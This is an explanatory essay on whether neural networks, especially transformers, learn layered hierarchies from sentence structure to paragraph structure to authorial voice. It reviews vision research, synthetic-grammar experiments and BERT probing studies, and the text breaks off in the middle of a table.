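# Do neural networks learn a hierarchy of patterns, from sentence structure to paragraph structure to authorial voice?

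## What the claim says and where it came from

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts by working through examples. According to a common explanation, the network learns patterns, then patterns of those patterns, and so on. For images, this hierarchy runs from edges to shapes to objects. For text, it would run from the order of subject, verb and object, to how the sentences in a paragraph fit together, to the voice of a particular author.

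Decent evidence supports the explanation for images, but people seem to have extended it to text largely by analogy. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the networks that process text have a different architecture.

### Layers, activations and features

A single unit of a network does very little. LeCun (2016), in a set of lecture slides, describes the perceptron of 1957, which he calls the first learning machine. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 if not. With suitable weights it can tell a letter A from a letter B. Units in current networks do almost the same sum:

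$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a non-linear function such as max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. The result y is the unit's activation. The blog explainer *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models* gives an example in which three units with activations 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2 feed a fourth through weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. Leaving f aside, the fourth unit receives 0.45 − 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.27.

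A layer is one of the processing steps that a network applies in sequence, and depth is the number of layers. Without the function f, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A language model receives text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "It's time to go to the", likely tokens include "store", "office" and "movies". Training compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. It uses no separate labels for the subject of a sentence, the turns in an argument or the author of a page. If the model represents these features, it does so because they helped predict the next token or because they were correlated with something else that did.

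Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a stored vector for that token. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation to it, so the stream after layer 10 is the starting vector plus ten contributions. Part of each layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, attention scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. For example, the verb that comes after "the ferry that the islanders love" has to agree with "ferry", and attention can fetch the information "singular" from four words back, past the plural "islanders". The rest of the layer works on each token separately.

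A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Word vectors are the easiest example. Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* lists some of the relations that Google's word vectors captured: Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany, and mouse is to mice as dollar is to dollars. If the step from singular to plural is roughly the same for many nouns, then "plural" is a direction, and one can measure how far along it any word lies.

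Researchers in this field often use two tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the activations at one layer, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. If the probe succeeds on new text, the information is available at that layer, though the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network does use it. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and check how the output changes. If copying from a sentence about "ferries" into one about "ferry" switches the predicted verb from "carries" to "carry", the network was using information in the activations at that layer and token.

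### From the cat's cortex to ImageNet

The idea of stacked detectors owes a lot to experiments on vision in cats. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent several hours recording from one cell in a cat's visual cortex when they inserted a slide with a black dot into their instrument. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the straight shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

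Hubel and Wiesel sorted such cells into two types. A simple cell responds best to an edge at one orientation in one fixed place, while a complex cell responds to its preferred orientation anywhere within a wider area. According to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*, they guessed that each simple cell receives input from several cells in the relay station between eye and cortex, whose small receptive fields line up along one orientation. A complex cell could then pool the outputs of several simple cells. Their guess involves composition, in which one level forms its features by combining those of the level below. Later work added more levels, and *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives the usual summary: simple edges in the primary visual cortex, shapes and textures in a later area called V4, and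 specific objects in the infero-temporal region.

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima implemented the scheme in a program, the neocognitron, which alternated S-cells that detect local features with C-cells that tolerate small shifts in their position. It learned its features without labels, and people used it to recognise handwritten Japanese characters. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) name it as the root of the convolutional network, which came to dominate computer vision. They add that the neocognitron lacked a method for training all the layers together on labelled examples. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. Units at different positions share their weights, so a detector for vertical edges works everywhere in the image. Pooling units then keep the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which gives them the same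 role as complex cells.

Nobody designed the features in such a network, so researchers had to examine it to find out what they responded to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To see what a feature responded to, they kept its activation, set everything else in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. They did this for a random sample of features, using the nine strongest activations of each. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole keyboards and whole dogs in varying poses.

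The method is good, but people labelled the features by eye, and the results are less tidy than the summary. One layer 5 feature, whose top nine images seemed to have little in common, responded to the grass behind the objects, so a feature near the top of the network was detecting a texture. In another test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a car. The strongest layer 5 feature responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel, so what a network represents most strongly may not be what most affects its output.

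The widely repeated version of the claim comes from the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues. In their account, the first layer "typically" detects edges and the second "typically" detects motifs (particular arrangements of edges). The third "may" assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Later accounts tend to drop these hedges. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, states without qualification that deep layers learn a hierarchy of abstract concepts, although it concedes that pictures from inside the network are hard to interpret.

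### The step to text

The same review contains an early version of the claim for language, in one sentence stating that hierarchies like those in images exist in speech and text, "from sounds to phones, phonemes, syllables, words and sentences". That sentence is about language rather than networks, and its hierarchy stops at the sentence. The review describes no hierarchy when it explains what networks do with words. Each word becomes a vector with many active components, so that Tuesday lies near Wednesday and Sweden near Norway.

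Researchers soon looked inside text networks as they had with image networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), whose title echoes Zeiler and Fergus's, examined models that read text one character at a time. It reported individual cells that tracked the length of the current line, or whether the text was inside brackets or quotation marks. Some of these patterns span long stretches of text, but a long pattern need not be abstract. A quotation can go on for a page, and keeping track of it takes little more than a switch that flips at each quotation mark.

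Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given one of the clearest statements of the text version. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he describes a progression that starts with some words being much more common than others and moves through basic noun-verb structure, agreement and higher-level sentence structure to "the thematic structure of paragraphs". He says a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, an adjective and a noun but is terrible at choosing them, a slightly bigger one can write sentences but not paragraphs, and so on. He was explaining why bigger models do better, and he did not discuss which layers learn which patterns. He also called his underlying guess, that ideas in language follow a smooth long-tailed distribution, "pure speculation".

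A related popular idea, from the blog The Technium, is that a grammar rulebook is enough for a sentence, but a paragraph takes logic and an essay takes clear thinking. This hierarchy describes what writing demands and, again, doesn't involve a network's layers. The text version of the claim has no obvious originator, and none of these hierarchies includes an author's voice. Voice is a natural top level because it persists across everything an author writes, but whether a network has to learn the lower levels first is an open question.

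### A passage to try it on

Two short paragraphs will do for an example.

> The ferry carried the mail, the doctor on Thursdays, and once a piano, which nobody on the island could play. In March the company cancelled the ferry, so the mail now comes by helicopter, and the doctor hasn't come since.

"The ferry carries the mail" and "the company cancelled the ferry" both follow the order subject, verb, object. To predict "carries" rather than "carry", a network has to represent that "ferry" is singular and is the subject. To predict what follows "carries", it helps to represent that the verb still needs an object. The end of the first paragraph, about the piano that nobody could play, is harder because the object comes before its verb. A network that predicted an object after every such verb would wrongly predict one after "play".

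The paragraphs have their own organisation. The first makes a plain statement and adds to it, and the second reports a change and goes through its consequences. The second returns to the mail and the doctor in their original order but leaves out the piano. When predicting what follows "The doctor, so far,", it would help a network to represent that this paragraph is working through a list from the previous one, and that things have already turned out tolerably with the mail. Both facts make "does not" more likely.

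The writer's style also follows patterns. The writer alternates short, flat statements with trailing additions, often interrupts a clause with a word or phrase between commas ("therefore", "so far"), and ends each paragraph on a small, deadpan anticlimax. None of these habits identifies the writer on its own. To use them, a network would have to keep something like a running tally of them, separate from the information that the text is about a ferry, and let that tally slightly influence the choice of each later word.

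### Four claims in one

People who say that networks learn patterns of patterns usually mean several things at once.

One is a depth hierarchy, in which simpler features appear in earlier layers and more abstract ones in later layers. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures are evidence for this, and so is the much-cited ordering of grammatical tasks across the layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Composition is the stronger claim that the network computes the later features from the earlier ones, as an image network might compute "car" from windows and wheels. Suppose that probes on the ferry passage could read the subject of each verb at layer 4, but could read "this paragraph gives consequences" only at layer 15. The depth hierarchy would hold, but the network might have computed the paragraph feature from the paragraph break and the word "therefore", both of which entered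 the residual stream at the input, without using its analysis of subjects and verbs. Testing for composition would require disturbing the grammatical features and checking whether the paragraph feature changed.

A scale hierarchy orders features by how much text they cover, from the word to the sentence, the paragraph, and the author's work as a whole. This order can also differ from the order by depth. Working out that "piano" is the object of "play" may take several steps, each depending on the one before, though all of them happen within one sentence. The share of commas so far covers the whole text, yet a transformer could compute it in its first layer by attending evenly to all the earlier tokens and averaging. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies heavily on counts of roughly this kind. This is a problem for the claim, because it places authorial voice at the top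 of the hierarchy, while some marks of that voice are among the easiest features to compute.

The claim about training order is that a network learns simpler patterns before complex ones. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, studies how linguistic properties build up gradually in language models during training. In Zeiler and Fergus's image network, the order of learning matched the order of the layers. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, and the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. But the two orders can differ. A language model can store one of the simplest facts about English, that "the" is more common than "helicopter", in its very last step, where it converts the residual stream into probabilities. Amodei's ladder, by contrast, compares finished networks of different sizes rather than one network at different points in training.

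These separate claims are easy to confuse in a convolutional network, because its wiring ties three of them together. If every unit takes input from a patch three units wide in the layer below, a first-layer unit covers 3 pixels across, a second-layer unit 5 and a third-layer unit 7, so coverage has to grow with depth. In a plain stack like the one Zeiler and Fergus studied, layer 5 receives only layer 4's output, so it must build whatever it detects from layer 4's features, though a person would not necessarily recognise those features as parts. A transformer has neither constraint. Attention can reach the whole preceding text from the first layer, and the residual stream keeps early information available to late layers. If a transformer does show the hierarchy that people see in image networks, it learned that hierarchy in training without being forced to by its wiring. Findings from vision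 are therefore weaker evidence about text than they might seem.

### The picture without a tower

The rival view is that a language model represents many patterns of different sizes and adds up the ones relevant to the next word. *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models* says roughly that a very local pattern ("the last word was a singular noun") and a broad one ("an interior paragraph of a school essay is nearly over") both apply at the same spot, and the model combines them. On this view, imitating Shakespeare doesn't require a top level built on lower ones. The explainer describes a hypothetical unit that detects Shakespearean writing and raises the odds of "doth" and "wherefore", much as another unit detects singular nouns and raises the odds of verbs in "-s", but it labels this as speculation. In the ferry passage, the singular subject, the contrast with the mail, the approaching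 end of the paragraph and the deadpan manner would all affect the prediction of the words after "The doctor, so far,", and none would depend on the others.

This view has a fair amount of support. Next-token training reinforces any pattern that improves prediction, whatever its size. A transformer's architecture also allows this, as the comma example shows. LeCun and colleagues point out that features that can be active together are powerful even when they aren't stacked in layers, because n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ combinations, including ones that never appeared in training.

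The rival view leaves the depth of these models unexplained. If everything happened side by side, one very wide layer should be enough, and people would not build models with dozens. Some patterns also need intermediate results. It is hard to see how a network could represent the contrast between the doctor's fate and the mail's without first computing what happened to the mail. So a mixed version of the rival view is probably more likely, in which many short chains of computation, of different lengths and covering different amounts of text, run alongside each other and share parts where that helps.

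The two views lead to different measurable predictions. If voice is built on paragraph structure, and paragraph structure on sentence structure, a probe should fail to identify the author from early layers, and damaging the features for sentence structure should also disrupt those for paragraphs and voice. If the patterns are instead learned side by side, a probe should detect much of the author's voice in early layers, and a network with damaged grammar should still sound like the person it was imitating.

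## Theory and models trained on artificial grammars

Nobody knows the true hierarchy behind a natural text, or whether it has one, so it is hard to check whether a network has found it. Researchers get around this by inventing a language with a known hierarchy, training a network on samples from it, and looking for that hierarchy in the network. These experiments provide the cleanest evidence that networks can learn patterns of patterns, but they are also the furthest from real text, because the researchers guarantee that the hierarchy exists.

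Most of the invented languages are generated by context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a list of rules that each replace one symbol with a short string of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. A toy grammar of English could replace "sentence" with "noun phrase + verb phrase", then "verb phrase" with "verb + noun phrase", and so on until it produces "the ferry carried the mail". The replacements form a tree, with the starting symbol at the root and the words at the leaves. The network receives only the words and must infer the hidden symbols above them.

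### What depth makes possible

A simple grammar might start with one root symbol and split every symbol in two, three times over, to produce a string of eight. One way to identify the root from the string is to store every possible string with its answer. Another is to replace each pair of symbols with the hidden symbol that produced it, and repeat until one symbol is left. The second method needs only a table of pairs for each of the three steps. A network with a layer for each step can work this way, whereas a network with a single layer has to deal with all eight symbols at once.

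Theorists already knew that deep networks can represent hierarchical functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, extend the idea to transformers. They consider grammars in which every path from root to leaf has the same fixed length, so phrases cannot nest without limit. For these grammars, they construct by hand a transformer that predicts which words can come next and has both a depth hierarchy and composition. Its depth grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, and at each layer the residual stream holds the hidden symbols of the corresponding level as directions in a small subspace.

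But this proof shows only that a transformer can represent the hierarchy, not that training on any particular text would produce it. Nandakumar and colleagues set the attention weights themselves, based only on position, and do no training. They prove that this depth is enough, which leaves open whether fewer layers would also be enough. Their grammars also produce only finitely many sentences, so a large enough network could memorise them, though it would need exponentially many units.

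### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, asked how many examples a network needs to learn such a hierarchy through ordinary training. Their random hierarchy model generates classification tasks with n_c class labels and L levels of rules. Each label can expand into any of m strings of s symbols, each of those symbols can expand into any of m strings of s symbols from the next vocabulary down, and so on. The researchers pick the rules at random, except that no two symbols can share an expansion. The network must predict the label from the bottom string. The researchers call a symbol's m expansions synonyms because swapping one for another never changes the label.

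Suppose there are 8 classes, with s = 2, L = 3 and m = 4, and eight symbols in each vocabulary. A label expands into 2 symbols, then 4, then 8. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions with four options each, so each class contains 4⁷ = 16,384 strings and the whole task contains 131,072. The general formulas, for strings of length d = s^L, are

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}, \qquad P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

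where P_max is the number of strings and P* is the number of training examples at which a deep network's error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. In this case P* is 8 × 4³ = 512, or one string in 256. The formula for P* is a scaling law for large m, so 512 is only an order of magnitude. The gap widens quickly with depth. A fourth level would raise the number of strings to about 8.6 billion, but P* only to 2,048.

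In the experiments, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers closely followed the formula for P*. On small tasks with two levels, two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to P_max. Deep networks in which every first-layer unit receives the whole string as input gave results similar to the convolutional ones, so the advantage of deep networks doesn't come only from wiring them like a tree.

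A network can find hidden symbols that it never sees by counting how often pairs of visible symbols occur with each class. Suppose a hidden symbol X can expand into the pair *ab* or the pair *cd*. When X is common in a class, *ab* and *cd* are equally common there, so the two pairs occur with the same classes in the same proportions. A pair from a different hidden symbol will usually show different proportions. The counts are therefore enough to sort the pairs into groups, each of which stands for a hidden symbol. Replacing each pair with its group halves the length of the string, and the counting can then be repeated one level up.

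The same counting explains the figure of 512. Within each class, three choices among four options determine the first two symbols of a string, so 64 equally likely routes lead to the 32 pairs that the rules allow, an average of two per pair. Because the rules are random, some pairs get more routes than others. This variation is the signal, and its relative size is about 1/√2. With 512 examples spread over 8 classes and 32 pairs, each combination appears about twice, and sampling noise makes counts that small also vary by about 1/√2 of their average. The signal therefore becomes as large as the noise at roughly 512 examples.

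To test whether trained networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting activations from the second layer on, swaps one level up from the third layer on, and so forth. This is very direct evidence of a hierarchy across layers, although the convolutional architecture forces part of it. It doesn't support the claim about training order, because the network became insensitive to swaps at every level at the same training set size.

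Deep convolutional networks learned hierarchical tasks only when the lower levels of the hierarchy correlated with the target. Cagnetta and colleagues also built tasks with the same kind of tree but with rules that make every pair occur equally often with every class. On these tasks, the networks did little better than guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The simplest such task is parity, where the label depends on whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and anything less than the whole string gives no hint of the label. Text looks more favourable for learning, since neighbouring words predict each other fairly well.

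The researchers also tried their formula on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol, which gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what real networks need. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and varying them could make the formula match many different results.

The scaling law rested on experiments and a heuristic argument until Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the part about deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a convolutional network with L layers, trained by gradient descent one layer at a time, learns the task from roughly m^L examples. The failure of shallow networks is still a conjecture. Their network is also built to group the symbols into blocks of the right size, which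 nobody could do for English.

### From class labels to the next token

Language models train without class labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, adapted the random hierarchy model by hiding the last symbol of each string and having the network predict it from the others. The last symbol serves as the label. If two pairs of symbols occur with the same final symbols in the same proportions, they probably have the same parent.

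Distance matters in this version. The last symbol correlates most strongly with the symbols that share its parent, less with those that share only a grandparent, and so on up the tree in steps. Weaker correlations take more data to detect, so the higher hidden symbols need more examples. With v symbols in the vocabulary, the number of examples needed to reach level ℓ is about

$$P_\ell \approx v\, m^{2\ell-1}$$

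For v = 32 and m = 8, that comes to about 256 examples for the first level, 16,000 for the second and a million for the third. Three-layer transformers trained on this grammar improved in steps at roughly these training set sizes. Convolutional networks trained on a similar grammar also began to encode each level of hidden symbols at about the predicted size.

A network therefore learns the levels together when it has to predict a label at the root, but from the bottom up when it has to predict the next token. The next-token result resembles the claim about training order, but it concerns the amount of data. A network could still learn the levels in some other order as it works through a given training set.

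Cagnetta and Wyart then tested part of the theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, using transformers that read one character at a time. In the plays, the correlation between two characters fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. The theory then predicts that the training set must grow as the 2.8th power of the stretch of text a model can use, so doubling that stretch takes about seven times as much data. Transformers with different context lengths stopped improving about where the theory predicted. This supports a modest kind of scale hierarchy, in which longer patterns take more data to learn. It isn't evidence that the transformers built hidden symbols, because any learner that relies on correlations would be limited by the same sampling noise.

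Both versions of the model fix the shape of the tree in advance, so the network never has to work out where one phrase ends and the next begins. English readers do have to. Most people take "the complex houses" as a noun phrase, and have to start again if "houses" turns out to be the verb. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol expand into either two or three symbols, so three symbols in a row could be one unit, or a pair followed by the start of something else. The number of possible trees now grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. (That would be a problem for Nandakumar and colleagues' hand-built transformer, whose size grows with the number of tree shapes.)

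Even so, an algorithm can recover the rules using only the correlations between adjacent pairs and triples of symbols and the root label. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. Parley and colleagues found that the number of examples convolutional networks and transformers needed was consistent with this prediction, so ambiguity and variable tree shapes don't invalidate the theory. However, the task was again to name the root, not to predict the next token.

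### Transformers trained on context-free grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, worked at a more realistic scale. They trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, to predict the next token in strings from grammars they designed. Their hardest grammar has seven levels, counting the root and the text, with only three symbols at each level below the root. Each hidden symbol has three or four rules, and each rule produces two or three symbols. A typical string contains about 250 ones, twos and threes. Because there are so few symbols, a short stretch could have come from many different parent symbols. The researchers estimate that a person who had the rules would need perhaps half an hour and scratch paper to check whether one string follows them. The models trained on 4.9 billion tokens of fresh samples, with no information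 about the trees that produced them.

Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the trained models could usually complete it without breaking a rule. Their accuracy depended on how attention handled position. The original GPT-2 design encodes each token's absolute position, and on the hardest grammar its predictions were about ten times further from the true probabilities than those of a variant that uses the distance between tokens (a divergence of 0.00455 against 0.00043).

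Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes on the last layer to predict the hidden symbols above each token. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar. DeBERTa is a transformer trained to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The final column gives the accuracy of probes on a network with random weights.

| Height of the hidden symbol | GPT-2 design | With relative distances | DeBERTa | Untrained |
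|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level above the text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 2 levels | 97.6% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 3 levels | 94.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| 4 levels | 88.4% | 92.9% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| 5 levels (just below the root) | 85.9% | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

DeBERTa's 77.5% for the highest symbols is only 8.9 points above the 68.6% that random weights give in the untrained column. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked token is usually easy to guess from the 20 or so tokens around it, so DeBERTa gains little from representing anything near the root.

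Repeating the probing at each layer showed that symbols near the root become readable only in the deeper layers. This is probably the paper's most important finding for the claim about text, because a transformer's architecture doesn't impose that order. The order must have come from training or from the number of steps needed to work out the symbols.

There is also some evidence that the models combine smaller phrases into larger ones. A probe could identify a phrase's hidden symbol from only the phrase's last token and that token's immediate neighbours. Attention from the end of one phrase also went disproportionately to the ends of the phrases just before it. A textbook parsing algorithm needs this step because, to establish that two adjacent phrases form a larger one, it has to look up what the first phrase was, and that information is at the first phrase's last token. Allen-Zhu and Li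 conclude that the models largely imitate such an algorithm.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because nobody ran the direct test of altering the stored symbols to see whether the larger phrases changed. The researchers also trained a variant whose attention simply averages over fixed-length windows of preceding text, whatever they contain, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. It still learned the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 design, and a probe read its highest symbols with 93.5% accuracy. Attention to phrase ends may help, but it can't be the only way to represent the tree.

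In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of three bottom-level symbols with a bag of interchangeable tokens, much as "noun" stands for many words. The trained model's embeddings, the vectors it stores for tokens before any layer runs, were grouped by bag. The equivalent in English would be word embeddings grouped by part of speech.

Two other results suggest caution in applying these findings to real language. First, models trained only on correct strings coped poorly with errors. Given the opening of a string with 15% of its symbols scrambled, they completed it properly about 30% of the time. Mixing some faulty strings into the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of fault. Second, a grammar taken from a standard collection of parsed English sentences was too easy to be useful. Its sentences average 28 tokens, local clues are usually enough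 to parse them, and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters can learn the grammar, compared with 86 million in the main experiments. English grammar may not require the long chains of computation that these artificial languages were designed to require.

### Why the layers have to train together

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran their probes during training. After 2,500 steps, the probes identified the lowest hidden symbols with 99.5% accuracy and the highest with 68.7%, about the same as in an untrained network. After 50,000 steps, accuracy on the highest had reached 80.5%. Accuracy on symbols three levels above the text rose from 57.2% to 93.3% over the same period, and it kept rising slowly while the network was still learning the levels above.

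Allen-Zhu and Li hold that a network's layers have to train together rather than one after another, because training the deeper layers may help correct the features in the lower ones. They call this process backward feature correction. Roughly, a lower layer begins by fitting whatever it can, including a crude version of patterns that belong higher up. When an upper layer learns those patterns properly, the lower layer no longer has to approximate them and can represent its own level more accurately. This explanation comes from their separate theoretical work, and they use it to interpret the grammar experiments. The probe results fit it, but they would look much the same if the lower layers simply needed longer to train.

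The warning seems to contradict the proof by Ren and colleagues, in which each layer trains separately. They attribute the difference to the kind of data. Their method works if the signal reaching a lower layer is clean, meaning that a layer that fits it won't pick up distorted versions of higher patterns. The random hierarchy model guarantees this because its branches are independent. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical work as a case where the signal isn't clean and layer-by-layer training fails.

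Because language is so ambiguous, it seems more likely to be a case of that sort. If it is, the higher patterns would partly shape the final form of the lower ones, so "patterns, then patterns of patterns" could be a fair description of a finished network but a misleading description of how it learned.

### Hierarchical and linear rules

In the experiments so far, the networks had few ways to succeed without learning the hierarchy. Linguists have a test in which a simpler rule fits the training data equally well. Moving "does" to the front turns "My walrus does move" into a question, and also works for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". Both questions fit a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and a hierarchical rule (move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb). The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces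 the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Experimenters train a network from scratch on questions that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different results.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) recounts early evidence against hierarchical learning. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks generalised hierarchically only when the researchers supplied the parse trees, and two later groups found the same failure in transformers. But in 2023, Murty and colleagues kept training a transformer long after it had got every training example right, and it began to follow the hierarchical rule. They called this structural grokking, after the term for networks that start to generalise long after fitting their training data.

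Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the networks that failed also differed from Murty and colleagues' successful transformer in training objective. The failed networks were trained only to produce the question from the statement, while the transformer was a language model, trained to predict every token of both. So Ahuja and colleagues used small transformers to compare five objectives on five tasks, including questions in German, passive sentences and verb agreement. Language modelling consistently produced the hierarchical rule, but the other four objectives often didn't. One of the four used the same kind of network and the same text but counted errors only on the output, and that change alone made hierarchical generalisation unreliable. The reason may be that statements like the one about the singing walrus appeared in the training data as sentences to copy, and a model that has to predict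 them learns something about their structure.

The language model retained the linear rule even when it followed the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads (the separate units of attention within a layer) and found parts of the trained network that followed each rule. The two kinds coexisted throughout training, and this ended only when the researchers added examples that fit the hierarchical rule alone. The late onset that Murty and colleagues reported fits the claim that simple patterns come before complex ones, but in these networks the simple rule seems to compete with the complex one rather than lead to it. Models trained on natural text get far more varied evidence and may develop differently.

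Transformers did not always generalise hierarchically either. Ahuja and colleagues wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for the verb agreement task and scored each on its simplicity and its fit to the data. The transformers generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but not in a case where the linear grammar did. This is a correlation across a few cases, but it suggests that a network will learn a hierarchy when a hierarchical grammar best combines simplicity with fit to the training data. These tests also measure only the network's outputs, so they provide no evidence about what each layer does.

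### What a tree leaves out

If the answer depends on the data, it matters how closely real text resembles these grammars, and the resemblance weakens above the sentence level. In a context-free grammar, how a symbol expands depends only on that symbol. The second paragraph of the ferry passage returns to the mail and the doctor in the order the first introduced them. Repeating an arbitrary list in its original order is a standard example of what context-free rules can't do in general. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that such rules cover most, but not all, sentence structures in natural languages, and they make no claim about paragraphs.

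Authorial voice fits even less well. The ferry writer's habits affect choices in every branch of the tree. A random hierarchy model could reproduce this if it had the author at the root and a separate set of symbols for each author, with slightly different preferences at every level. Although the author would be at the top of the tree, those preferences would also show in the bottom row, where simple counts could detect them, as with the ferry writer's commas.

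## Reading sentence structure from the layers

If language models trained on real text build trees, we are most likely to find them in single sentences, because English sentences resemble the artificial grammars more closely than paragraphs or style do. Much of the evidence comes from BERT, an older model that is small by current standards and, unlike most current language models, fills in masked words using the text on both sides. But the idea that language models handle grammar first and meaning later comes mostly from two 2019 studies of BERT.

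### Agreement across other nouns

English speakers often produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", an example that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) takes from research on human language. The verb should agree with "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" comes right before it. A network that had only learned which words tend to appear side by side should make this mistake constantly. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether recurrent networks could choose correctly between a singular and plural verb when other nouns separated it from its subject.

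*Derivational Probing* (2025) ran a version of the test on BERT, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. A pair might contain "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the researchers masked each token in turn and combined the probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens. The 12-layer version of BERT scored the grammatical sentence higher in 984 pairs, and the 24-layer version did so in 983.

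Scores this high are hard to explain if the network just matches the verb to the nearest noun. But the subject is the first noun in all these sentences, so a network could also pass by matching the verb to the first noun. That is a linear rule, much like "move the first auxiliary verb" in the experiments on forming questions. The scores also don't show what happens at each layer, so researchers turned to probes.

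### Trees as distances

A probe could read "singular" or "plural" from the activations at the verb. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning went further and tried to recover the whole parse of a sentence from one layer's activations.

They worked with dependency trees, in which every word except the main verb hangs from one other word. In "The ferry that the islanders love carries the mail", "ferry" hangs from "carries", "love" hangs from "ferry", and "islanders" hangs from "love". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Ferry" is one link from "carries", though it comes five words earlier. "Islanders" comes only two words earlier but is three links away. A network that represented these distances could use them to choose "carries" over "carry".

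Their structural probe looks for the same distances in the activations. If h_i and h_j are the activations for words i and j, the probe computes

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

where B is a matrix that picks out some directions in the activations and rescales them. Training adjusts B to make these distances match the distances in the tree, averaged over all pairs of words in many sentences. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researchers compute all the distances and join the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length. They then score the result by the share of links that also appear in the reference parse.

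The probe uses the same B for every sentence, so it can't store individual trees. When it succeeds on new sentences, the activations must contain something that varies with the parse. In BERT, the probe worked best in the middle layers. But a good score at layer 7 doesn't show whether the network built the tree from smaller phrases or worked it out some other way. The probe also measures only grammar, so researchers had to compare different kinds of information to find out whether grammar comes before meaning.

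### The BERT pipeline

Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah made one such comparison in 2019. They trained probes on each layer of the 12-layer BERT for ten tasks, which they sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic. The table gives the layer at which each probe did best, as compiled by Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

| Task | What the probe has to tell | Group | Best layer |
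|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How long the sentence is | Surface | 3 |
| Word content | Which of a set of words it contains | Surface | 4 |
| Tree depth | How deep its parse tree is | Syntactic | 6 |
| Top constituent | Which phrases make up its top level | Syntactic | 7 |
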